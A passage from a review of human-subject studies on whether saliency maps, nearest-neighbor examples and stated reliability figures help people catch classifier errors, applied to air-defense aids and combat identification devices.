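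In the husky task, the researchers had deliberately trained the network on biased photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A map that marks the snow reveals the whole trick, because anyone can see that the marked region is snow. A person who can also tell the animals apart then knows when the network errs:

(husky ∧ snow) ∨ (wolf ∧ grass) → the network errs

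The leaves were unfamiliar to the workers, and overall shape did not distinguish the two families. The maps directed attention to details such as veins and edges, and the difference was apparently visible once people knew where to look. In both tasks, the same cue decided many images, and it had a definite place where a person could look and work out what it was. With the foxes, people could not work out the cue by looking. The network had often confused the two species, and the regions the maps marked looked much alike in both.

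Colin and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how similar the marked regions of the two classes were. The maps helped less when the regions were more similar. The correlation was strong but rests on only three tasks, which differed in many other ways. Standard computed measures of whether a map marks the pixels that drive the score did not predict which maps would help people.

The husky problem could also arise in air defense. If every training picture of a missile came from the same test range, a network might learn to recognize the range's control tower. An instructor who looked at 20 saliency maps and saw the tower marked in each one could teach operators beforehand to distrust the aid near towers. The operators could then apply this rule without seeing any maps themselves.

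### Whether maps help people reject wrong advice

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, came closer to the operator's task. They showed 320 online participants photographs, each with a neural network's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a saliency map. About half judged everyday ImageNet images, and the rest judged dog breeds, which most people know much less about.

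The researchers chose unaltered photographs so that the network classified half of them correctly. One of the maps they compared came from a separate program that marks whatever stands out in a picture and uses no information about the classifier. Another method, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label.

| Shown with the label | Everyday images: correct labels accepted | Everyday images: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
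|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Confidence and unrelated map | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |

Neither real map helped people reject wrong labels. On the dog images, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps caught fewer than a third of the errors. Those who saw the unrelated map caught the most, probably because it looked like a poor explanation and made them distrust the labels, including correct ones. The maps mainly changed what Guo and colleagues call the reliance level, meaning how often people followed the advice, and did little to improve their choice of when to follow it.

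Such a shift can still raise accuracy when the network is usually right. Suppose it labels 1,000 images and gets 20 wrong, and people behave as they did with the dogs. Adding the Extremal Perturbation map would lead them to accept about 38 more of the 980 correct labels and catch about two fewer of the 20 errors. Overall accuracy would rise even though people had become worse at catching errors, which the map was supposed to help them do.

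This may be much of what happened with the everyday images. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match the normal mix of ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a map. The easy photographs, which make up about three-quarters of that mix, had the most influence. On those that the network had labeled correctly, people with Grad-CAM maps were right 98% of the time, compared with 92% for people without a map. On dogs, people with maps were less accurate than a simple rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50%. (The study also tested similar training images as an explanation, and these did better than maps on everyday images.)

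Saliency maps should be more useful when an error comes from a hidden shortcut, as they were with the huskies. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They added a cue, such as a hospital's text tag on X-rays or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. The resulting networks relied on the cue so heavily that when it was added to an image of another class, they switched their answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

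In computed comparisons, maps usually marked a visible tag, but they often did so even for networks that ignored it. Each map received a score for its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning the two were identical. On X-rays of hands, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that did not, so a person who saw the tag marked would learn rather little about whether the network used it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any method, even for someone who knew about it.

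Adebayo and colleagues then had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible planted cues. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the results of a concept test, which measures how much the output depends on a feature that somebody has named in advance. These were the median ratings:

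| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the concept test decided against the flawed classifier. The researchers conclude that maps are ineffective here, which seems a little harsh. People with maps gave the flawed classifier a 3, one point lower than the sound one, and that rating might be enough to make an engineer investigate. The medians are also rough, since warned participants without an explanation preferred the flawed classifier to the sound one. But a map that moves people from "probably" to "not sure" is a weak safeguard. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply that proposes another way to compare explanation methods,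 argues that some of these methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. In a randomized trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. According to Chapagai and colleagues, showing explanations did not offset the harm that such a model did. This is probably the most relevant result for operators, because the participants were trained professionals doing a task from their own field. None of the user studies in this section tested military operators or used radar images.

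### Maps as a warning signal at a new hospital

A saliency map may contain a useful warning that people fail to use. Chapagai and colleagues calculated, without human users, whether maps could be used to distinguish a network's correct answers from its wrong ones, particularly after the network was moved to a new hospital. Such a move resembles an air-defense battery taking its aid to a new region.

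The researchers trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital: a convolutional network, the usual type for images, and a transformer, a newer design. They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each X-ray required a yes-or-no decision on up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so there were many errors for a warning signal to flag.

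To turn each map into a number, the researchers measured how concentrated it was on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total inside the chest) / (share of the picture that the chest covers)

If the chest covers half of the picture and contains 80% of the map, then E is 1.6. For the convolutional network, the typical E was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct reports and false alarms at every hospital. If a plausible map were a sign of a correct answer, E would have been higher for correct reports.

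The next table compares E with the network's confidence, which is how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding. Each figure is the chance that a random correct report ranks above a random false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the effect of adding E to a detector that already used confidence and the network's consistency when the X-ray was mirrored.

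| Hospital | Map (E) | Confidence | Change from adding E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The data rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital. Confidence was more useful than E, though it was also limited. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest E reduced it to 50.3%.

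The drop of 0.023 in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between map concentration and error reversed. At the training hospital, among reports with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, reports with more concentrated maps were more often right. Two other kinds of map also showed a reversal between these hospitals, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

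Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings. Suppose that reports of an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps and reports of scarring have diffuse ones. If the heart reports are mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another, a concentrated map will be a bad sign at the first and a good sign at the second, even if the map for each finding looks the same at both. An air-defense crew that had learned on a training range to trust concentrated maps could be misled in the same way.

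The researchers also explain why maps reveal so little about errors. A confident false alarm requires strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct report. The map therefore shows the network relying on a sensible region in both cases.

The main weakness of this test is that E is a crude summary. A radiologist might notice that a map marks a rib or a medical tube inside the chest, but E would count that map as a success. The study had no readers, so we can't tell from it how much they would notice. But its comparison of the maps with radiologists' markings is not encouraging. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the outlined abnormality 57.5% of the time, while radiologists who marked a single point hit it 88.8% of the time. A reader who rejected every report with a misplaced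 map would therefore reject many correct ones.

Maps did help in one exploratory analysis, in which the researchers refitted the detector with labeled cases from the new hospital. Adding E improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. But the researchers recommend first using local labeled cases to reset the thresholds and the confidence scores. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected under 1% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the training hospital, although it still ranked patients with edema fairly well.

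### What ratings measure

Developers can improve how saliency maps look, and people appreciate the improvement. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared gradient maps from three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it, and the third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal grids. They asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for 20 images from 1 to 5 on whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

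| Version | Sufficient information | Trust | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial and smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the smoothed version's map the easiest to understand. Some said it matched the object better. The students preferred these maps, and the differences in the ratings were large and highly significant.

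The ratings cannot establish that the maps improved anyone's decisions, because the students did not have to predict an output or reject a wrong label. A sharp outline of a dog looks convincing whether the label is "dog" or "cat". The students trusted the ordinary version least, although it was right about 10 percentage points more often on unaltered photographs than the two adversarially trained versions. The adversarially trained versions did better on images altered to fool them, where they were right more than half the time and the ordinary version only 5% of the time. But nothing suggests that the students could see this advantage in the maps, and an operator who chose an aid by the look of its explanations could easily pick one that makes twice as many errors on unaltered photographs.

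## Similar examples as explanations

A classification aid can also support its answer with stored cases. Next to a missile symbol, the screen might show the three recorded tracks that most resemble the new one, each labeled with what the object turned out to be. Unlike the information in a saliency map, these labels come from outside the network. If two of the three objects were landing jets, the operator has good reason to doubt the missile classification.

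Similar examples helped people catch a classifier's errors in some experiments but made the errors look more convincing in others. The effect depends largely on how the aid picks the examples and what it shows with them.

### How the aid finds similar cases

Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel works badly, because moving a jet slightly to the left changes a large share of the pixels. Software therefore compares numbers from inside the network. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

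1. Engineers run every labeled training case through the trained network and store the outputs of one chosen layer. This list of numbers is the case's embedding.
2. When a new input arrives, the software computes its embedding in the same way.
3. It calculates the distance from the new embedding to every stored one.
4. It shows the k closest cases, called the nearest neighbors, with their labels.

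Here is an invented example in which each embedding has only two numbers. The straight-line distance between embeddings a and b is

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²)

The new track has the embedding (6, 4).

| Stored case | Embedding | Distance from the new track |
|---|---|---|
| Missile A | (7, 4) | 1.0 |
| Missile B | (8, 5) | 2.2 |
| Landing jet | (4, 2) | 2.8 |
| Drone | (9, 8) | 5.0 |
| Cruising jet | (12, 8) | 7.2 |

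With k = 3, the operator sees two missiles and a landing jet. Engineers could reasonably have chosen a different measure. Dong and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists and ignores their magnitude. The cruising jet's embedding points in the same direction as the new track's, so it would move from last place to first, and the operator would no longer see the landing jet.

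The neighbors also depend on which layer of the network is used to find them. Dong and colleagues used different layers of an image network to find neighbors for a photograph of a blue car on a white background. The early layers gave pictures with similar colors but little similarity in shape. The middle layers gave cars with similar hoods and headlights, and the neighbors from the deepest layers included some vehicles that looked quite unlike the original. An operator might draw a different conclusion from each set, even though the photograph and the network were the same.

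The neighbors may also have had no effect on the decision. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives the input the most common label among the stored cases most similar to it. More often, the network classifies the input by itself and the software looks up similar cases afterward. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* that such examples do not reflect how the classifier decided.

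The same method works on sensor data. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues designed a display for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical signal) that shows an input's neighbors individually and in summary. The user can also edit the signal and see how the output changes. An operator might use a similar tool to see how the aid would classify the same track with a shallower descent.

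### Neighbors, prototypes and contrasting examples

An aid can show the nearest neighbors from every class, as in the table, or only from the class it proposes. If it proposes "missile" and shows only missiles, the operator never sees the landing jet, however closely it resembles the new track. The operator can then question the answer only by noticing that the new track does not look much like the missiles.

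A prototype is a typical member of a class, such as a typical missile track. An aid might show the same prototype beside every missile symbol. The operator can compare the current track with the prototype, but doesn't learn from it about the cases most like the current track.

A contrasting example resembles the new input but belongs to another class. In the invented example, the landing jet is the obvious choice. A counterfactual is similar, but the software creates it by altering the input slightly until the network's answer changes, instead of finding a stored case.

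Comparative examples can make an aid look worse. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested two displays with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a network guesses what a person is drawing. When the network failed, people who saw examples of what they had meant to draw felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations. Operators need to know those limitations, so a lower opinion might have been the better result. The experiment measured perceptions and did not test whether people could predict the next failure.

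### What mixed labels and distant neighbors suggest

If the neighbors belong to different classes, the network probably does not separate those classes cleanly around the new track, and its answer deserves less confidence. Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 1,000 tracks. The neighbors have mixed labels for 15 of the 20 errors and for 85 of the 980 correct answers. Answers with mixed neighbors are then wrong 15% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for the others. An operator with time to check 100 answers reliably could find three-quarters of the errors by checking the ones with mixed neighbors. Overriding all 100 would improve accuracy only if the operator is right on more than 85% of those tracks.

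This inference fails when the network places an input among examples of the wrong class. A network that relies on engine flicker, for instance, may give a jet with hidden blades almost the same embedding as a missile. All three neighbors will then be missiles, which will make the error look correct. Mixed labels can also wrongly suggest an error. If the store holds 1,000 jets and 10 missiles, a real missile may have jets among its neighbors just because there are so many of them.

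If the nearest stored case is far away, the track may be unlike anything in the training data. The software always finds a nearest case, so the operator has to see the distance and know what distance is normal. In the invented example, a track at (30, 32) would still get three neighbors, but the closest would be 30 away instead of 1.

However, an unfamiliar track can still have a close neighbor. Training encourages a network to ignore details that did not help it separate the training classes, so a new type of missile that differs from a friendly jet only in those details could have the jet as a very close neighbor. Conversely, a harmless flight in unusual weather may have no close neighbor even though the aid classifies it correctly.

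Nguyen and colleagues tested how accurately the labels of similar training images classify unfamiliar images. They compared an ordinary network with a vote among the 20 training images nearest to the input in that network's embeddings. On ordinary photographs, the network was right 76.1% of the time and the vote 74.8%. On black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of object, the figures fell to 24.1% and 24.7%. Someone who followed the vote on the sketches would therefore have been wrong about as often as the network.

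### Predicting a classifier with and without neighbors

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, tested whether similar examples, or neighbors, help people predict a classifier's answers. The participants were 149 online workers, and the classifier decided whether a picture was related to baseball. Most of the unrelated pictures showed other sports.

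A network trained on general photographs turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) used those numbers to assign a label. To find neighbors, the researchers reduced the 4,096 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method designed to place similar items close together on a flat map, and measured distances on that map.

Participants worked through three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own classification, predicted the classifier's answer and rated their confidence, and then they received feedback. One group saw only the picture throughout. The other group also saw its four nearest neighbors in the second and third blocks. The classifier was normally over 90% accurate, but the researchers picked pictures so that it was right on 14 of every 20. The table gives the average number of correct predictions per block:

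| Block | Picture only | Neighbors in blocks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The differences in the second and third blocks were statistically significant. But a person who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. The group with neighbors only just passed that score in the last block, and the other group never reached it.

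Glasgow and colleagues report that the gain depended on how similar the neighbors were to the picture, but they plotted the share of the four neighbors that belonged to the class the classifier chose. Participants with neighbors predicted better than the other group when most of the neighbors belonged to that class, and worse when few did. They apparently expected the classifier to agree with the majority of the neighbors. This strategy had limited success because the researchers had chosen many pictures whose neighbors belonged to the other class. The classifier also used all 4,096 numbers, while the neighbors came from a map with only two.

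The neighbors also affected people's own classifications of the pictures. Participants who saw only the picture were right about 98% of the time in every block. The group that was later shown neighbors scored 98.9% in the first block, then 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbors appeared, so its error rate rose from about 1% to about 7%. On one picture, only 56% of people shown neighbors answered correctly, compared with 99% of those without. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures more as the machine did.

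Some participants may instead have confused the two questions, which would lower their scores without changing how they saw the picture. Either way, the result is worrying for air defense, where the operator's own reading of the track may be the only check on the aid. Designers could ask operators to record their own classification before the neighbors appear.

Participants' comments suggest that a few learned something about the classifier. One of the better performers had expected bats and gloves to matter most but came to think the field and uniforms mattered more. Some of the weaker performers found no pattern, and one wrote that only "my confusion" had changed.

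### Feature highlights against neighbors with known outcomes

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of explanation, examples and feature highlights. Feature highlights resemble saliency maps but mark words or table entries. The 26 participants, mostly highly educated and experienced with machine learning, talked through their reasoning as they worked. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the rest read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

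Each participant judged 16 cases alone and later judged them again with advice from a random forest, which was right on 10 of the 16. For eight cases, participants saw how much each feature had contributed to the forest's answer. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest training cases, each with the forest's answer and the correct one.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
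| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature highlights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Only the examples clearly made people more accurate than they were alone and more accurate than the AI. Examples and highlights both helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people did about as well with examples as they had alone, but worse with highlights.

The most useful part of the display was the AI's record on the two neighbors. Adding up the counts that Chen and colleagues report gives the following table:

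| AI's answers on the two neighbors | Decisions | AI right on the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 126 | 74% |
| One right, one wrong | 59 | 63% |
| Both wrong | 23 | 0% |

When the AI had made errors on two of the similar examples, this was a very good warning that its current answer was wrong. People heeded it and reached the right answer in 20 of the 23 decisions. A single error was almost no warning, because the AI was right on 62.5% of the cases overall. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, and different participants may have judged the same cases, so in normal use two errors would not always mean that the AI's current answer was wrong.

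The aid's record on similar stored cases can warn an operator only if the aid gets some of those cases wrong. A neural network that has memorized its training examples makes very few errors on them, so its record would nearly always look perfect. Its developer would need to draw the similar cases from labeled cases kept out of training.

The participants' reasoning helps explain the rest of the difference. Highlights tended to interrupt their own thinking. One person scanned the colored words instead of reading the biography, and several who had been right on their own deferred to the AI because they could not judge whether the weights made sense. With examples, people could look at the case first and then compare it. Some also learned new clues. One participant noticed that a biography mentioned the same organization as one of the examples, recognized that it had to do with teaching, and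 switched from "psychologist" to "teacher".

However, when the AI was right, participants who had been wrong without it reached the right answer less often with examples than with highlights (67% against 71% on income, and 58% against 72% on biographies). The study was small, and Chen and colleagues treat its numbers as exploratory. Talking aloud may also have made participants think harder than they normally would.

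### Marked regions against typical X-rays

In a larger comparison, run in 2022, physicians did better with marked regions than with example X-rays. The 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis beside the patient's.

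When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they did so 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each physician saw so few cases with wrong advice that the experiment may have missed a real effect. Physicians also followed both right and wrong advice faster when they saw boxes.

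This result does not really contradict the one from Chen and colleagues, because the comparison image was a prototype and gave no information about similar patients or the AI's past errors. A box shows a doctor where to look for something small. When the AI correctly reported a broken rib, 64% of physicians with boxes made the diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with a comparison image. Three radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good system, so real software might mark less helpful regions.

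### Examples that make errors look right

Suppose a network reads a badly written 4 as a 9. If the software then searches the training images for the 9s most similar to that 4, it will find unusual 9s that look rather like 4s, which make the wrong answer seem less absurd.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments on handwritten digits, with 349 people, in which those who saw similar examples rated the classifier's errors as more correct. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, report the same result from three user studies, also on handwritten digits. The examples did not increase trust in the system as a whole, and trust fell once the error rate reached about 3%.

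Rating an error as slightly less wrong does no harm if the operator still rejects it. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people reject a classifier's errors. They showed online participants photographs of birds with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw up to five similar photographs, or neighbors, from the proposed species. A third group saw neighbors with boxes linking five small patches of the new photograph, such as a wing, to the matching patches in each neighbor.

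The classifiers were right on half of the photographs in the test. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of correct decisions people would make on 1,000 birds if a classifier labeled 850 correctly, which is about these classifiers' normal accuracy. The 96.3% follows from the group's overall accuracy.

| Shown with the label | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct decisions per 1,000 birds |
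|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 89.9% | 41.2% | 826 |
| Confidence and neighbors | 96.3% | 33.2% | 868 |
| Confidence and matched parts | 86.0% | 53.5% | 811 |

People accepted more of the aid's answers, right or wrong, when they saw only similar examples, and fewer when the matching parts were also marked. Nguyen and colleagues think that the examples with marked parts were more varied and that boxes on irrelevant background may have made people suspicious.

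Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of 150 wrong labels, people shown matched parts would catch about 80 and people shown plain neighbors about 50. But people shown matched parts would also reject about 119 correct labels instead of 32. Matched parts are therefore better only if accepting a wrong label does roughly three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which may well be true for some classes in air defense.

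The groups used different classifiers, so they saw different photographs and errors, which weakens the comparison. The order also changed with everyday objects, where people who saw only the label and confidence scored 81.6%, compared with 78.9% for those who saw the better version of matched parts and 75.8% for those who saw plain neighbors. In the earlier saliency-map experiment by two of the same researchers, which used one classifier for all groups, people did better on everyday images with neighbors than with the maps or no explanation.

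Choosing typical examples instead of close ones may prevent errors from looking right. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with 98 people judging handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that was meant to be unfamiliar to them. The two displays picked three examples of the proposed digit in different ways:

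close examples: smallest distance between the stored image and the new image

typical examples: smallest distance between the stored image and the digit's prototype

The prototype was the pixel-by-pixel median of all training images of that digit, and the second distance counted only the regions that most influenced the network. Because the second formula does not include the new image, a misread digit can look obviously different from the examples beside it.

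On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the correctness of the network's errors at 2.49 when they saw typical examples and 2.83 when they saw close ones. They rated correct answers almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. The gain is modest but useful, since typical examples made people more doubtful about errors without making them more doubtful about everything. No group judged the digits without examples, so the study cannot show whether typical examples are better than none.

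### Why the experiments disagree

Whether people can see the aid's past errors seems to matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature explanations did. Wang and Yin used only stored cases that the AI got right, so people could never be warned by seeing two neighbors it got wrong. Nguyen and colleagues showed only neighbors from the class the aid proposed, which also removed any sign of disagreement.

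How useful examples are also depends on what people already know. Anyone can recognize most everyday objects, so extra pictures add little and may distract. People who know little about a task cannot judge whether a highlighted feature makes sense, but they can see that the AI was wrong on two similar cases. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. That was still below the AI's 62.5%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

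The studies disagree partly because some measured people's ratings and others measured their decisions. When Chen and colleagues asked people which display they preferred, 11 chose the highlights and 10 the examples, but 7 of the 11 who preferred highlights had made better decisions with examples.

Medical research on explanations of all kinds is similarly mixed. In the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, 13 studies measured performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

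These comparisons are slow and expensive to run, and some researchers have begun to use language models in place of participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) repeated several earlier experiments this way, including the one by Chen and colleagues. This may help a developer choose which displays to try first, but a language model's answers are not evidence of what an operator would do. The paper recommends the method only as a complement to tests with people.

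An air-defense aid would also need someone to establish what each stored object was. Patriot units faced so few missiles in 2003 that a store of real tracks would contain almost only friendly aircraft, so developers would have to add missiles from test ranges or simulations. If those differ from the enemy's missiles, the nearest neighbor of a real missile could be a friendly jet.

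## Stating the aid's reliability: experiments on target identification

A developer who has labeled cases can also use them to count how often the aid is right and give the operator the figure. The count can cover all of the aid's answers together, each kind of answer separately, or only cases like the one on the screen. Here are the three versions for the invented rule-based aid that gave 40 landing jets and 10 real missiles the same missile symbol:

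| What the figure covers | Figure for the operator |
|---|---|
| All answers together | The aid is right 96% of the time |
| Each kind of answer | "Aircraft" is right 100% of the time, "missile" 20% |
| Each case | "Missile" is 3% likely to be right for a track on the approach path and 69% likely for a track elsewhere |

An operator who has only the first figure will probably believe a missile symbol, although four in five are false. With the second figure, the operator knows that most are false but can't tell which of the 50 missile symbols are more likely to be real. The operator can tell them apart with the third figure, but someone first has to discover that the approach path matters or train a classifier whose score reflects it.

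### What "unknown" means

Separate figures for each answer matter a great deal for the query devices that several armies have developed for infantry. These work like IFF for aircraft. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of a Canadian defense research project, Bryant (2009) explains that the main drawback is the device's inability to identify anyone without a working transponder. Someone who doesn't reply may be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend with failed equipment.

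A "friend" reply is nearly always right, because an enemy would have to capture a transponder or imitate its signal to produce one. The meaning of "unknown" depends on who is in the area:

P(enemy | unknown) = enemies / (enemies + neutral people + friends × failure rate)

Suppose that 10% of friendly transponders fail, and that soldiers query 1,000 people in each of two places:

| | Checkpoint | Near a friendly base |
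|---|---|---|
| Friends, enemies, neutral people | 500, 300, 200 | 900, 60, 40 |
| "Unknown" results | 550 | 190 |
| Share of "unknown" that are enemies | 55% | 32% |
| Share of "unknown" that are friends | 9% | 47% |

The same device has similar overall accuracy in both places. If "unknown" counts as correct for everyone who is not a friend, the device is right 95% of the time at the checkpoint and 91% near the base. But a soldier who shoots at an "unknown" near the base is about five times as likely to be shooting at a friend as one who does so at the checkpoint.

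### Relying on an imperfect aid

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) tested 91 college students. The students looked at 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and reported whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They worked either alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance at every level of aid reliability, with average probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13. Whether the students should have trusted the aid less also depends on how often it was wrong. If 0.27 is the share of the aid's wrong answers that students accepted, and 0.13 the share of its correct answers that they rejected, a student with the 90% reliable aid would accept about 6 wrong answers and reject about 26 correct ones. With the 60% reliable aid, the student would accept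 about 24 wrong answers and reject about 18 correct ones. A student who knew the aid's reliability could therefore tell which mistake to watch for more.

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech thesis, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification system that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. The system's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they shot at, and the effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed. The sample is very small, but experiments with trained soldiers and real weapons are rare in this literature.

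### Telling people how often "unknown" is right

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable the device is. They first needed a way to measure reliance, since a participant who shoots at an "unknown" target may be following the device or their own judgment. Their measure, which Bryant describes, uses signal detection theory, a standard method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them.

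The method starts with the hit rate H, the share of enemies that a participant shoots at, and the false alarm rate F, the share of friends that the participant shoots at. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The two measures are

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias toward shooting: b = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

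Someone who shoots at 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0. Someone who shoots at 93% of enemies and 31% of friends has the same sensitivity but a bias of 0.5. Both tell friend from enemy equally well, but the second person is more willing to shoot.

The best bias depends on what "unknown" means. In a simulation with only friends and enemies, if both errors are equally bad and the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, it is

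best b = ln(enemies among the unknown / friends among the unknown) / d′

With a sensitivity of 2, the best bias is 0.69 if 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, and 0.35 if two-thirds are. A participant whose bias is above the best value over-relies on the device, treating "unknown" as stronger evidence of an enemy than it is, and one whose bias is below it under-relies.

Participants had trouble estimating the device's reliability. Those who thought it reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to their reliance on it. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, their trust and reliance became more appropriate. Bryant's summary does not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement.

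A soldier who is told how reliable the aid's "unknown" response is can use that figure to decide how readily to shoot at unknown targets in general, but not to tell which of them is a friend with a broken transponder. In the terms of Guo and colleagues, the figure can reduce reliance loss but not discrimination loss.

How a device displays its reliability also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that participants relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its answer and its reliability than when it showed them separately. Participants' sensitivity was higher with a design that used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. The summary does not explain this result, but perhaps participants could take in the graphic at a glance and spend more time looking at the target.

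People don't always use such information as hoped. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes another Canadian experiment, on a rifle sight that detects targets automatically. Before the test, the researchers told participants how reliable the sight was and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, said informed participants were more likely to identify targets in line with the sight's bias. Participants also detected targets much better with the sight than without it, whatever its bias.

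Following the bias may not have been the right response. A sight biased toward marking people as soldiers will usually mismark more civilians, so someone who knows about the bias has a reason to doubt the marks.

### A correct warning that did not help

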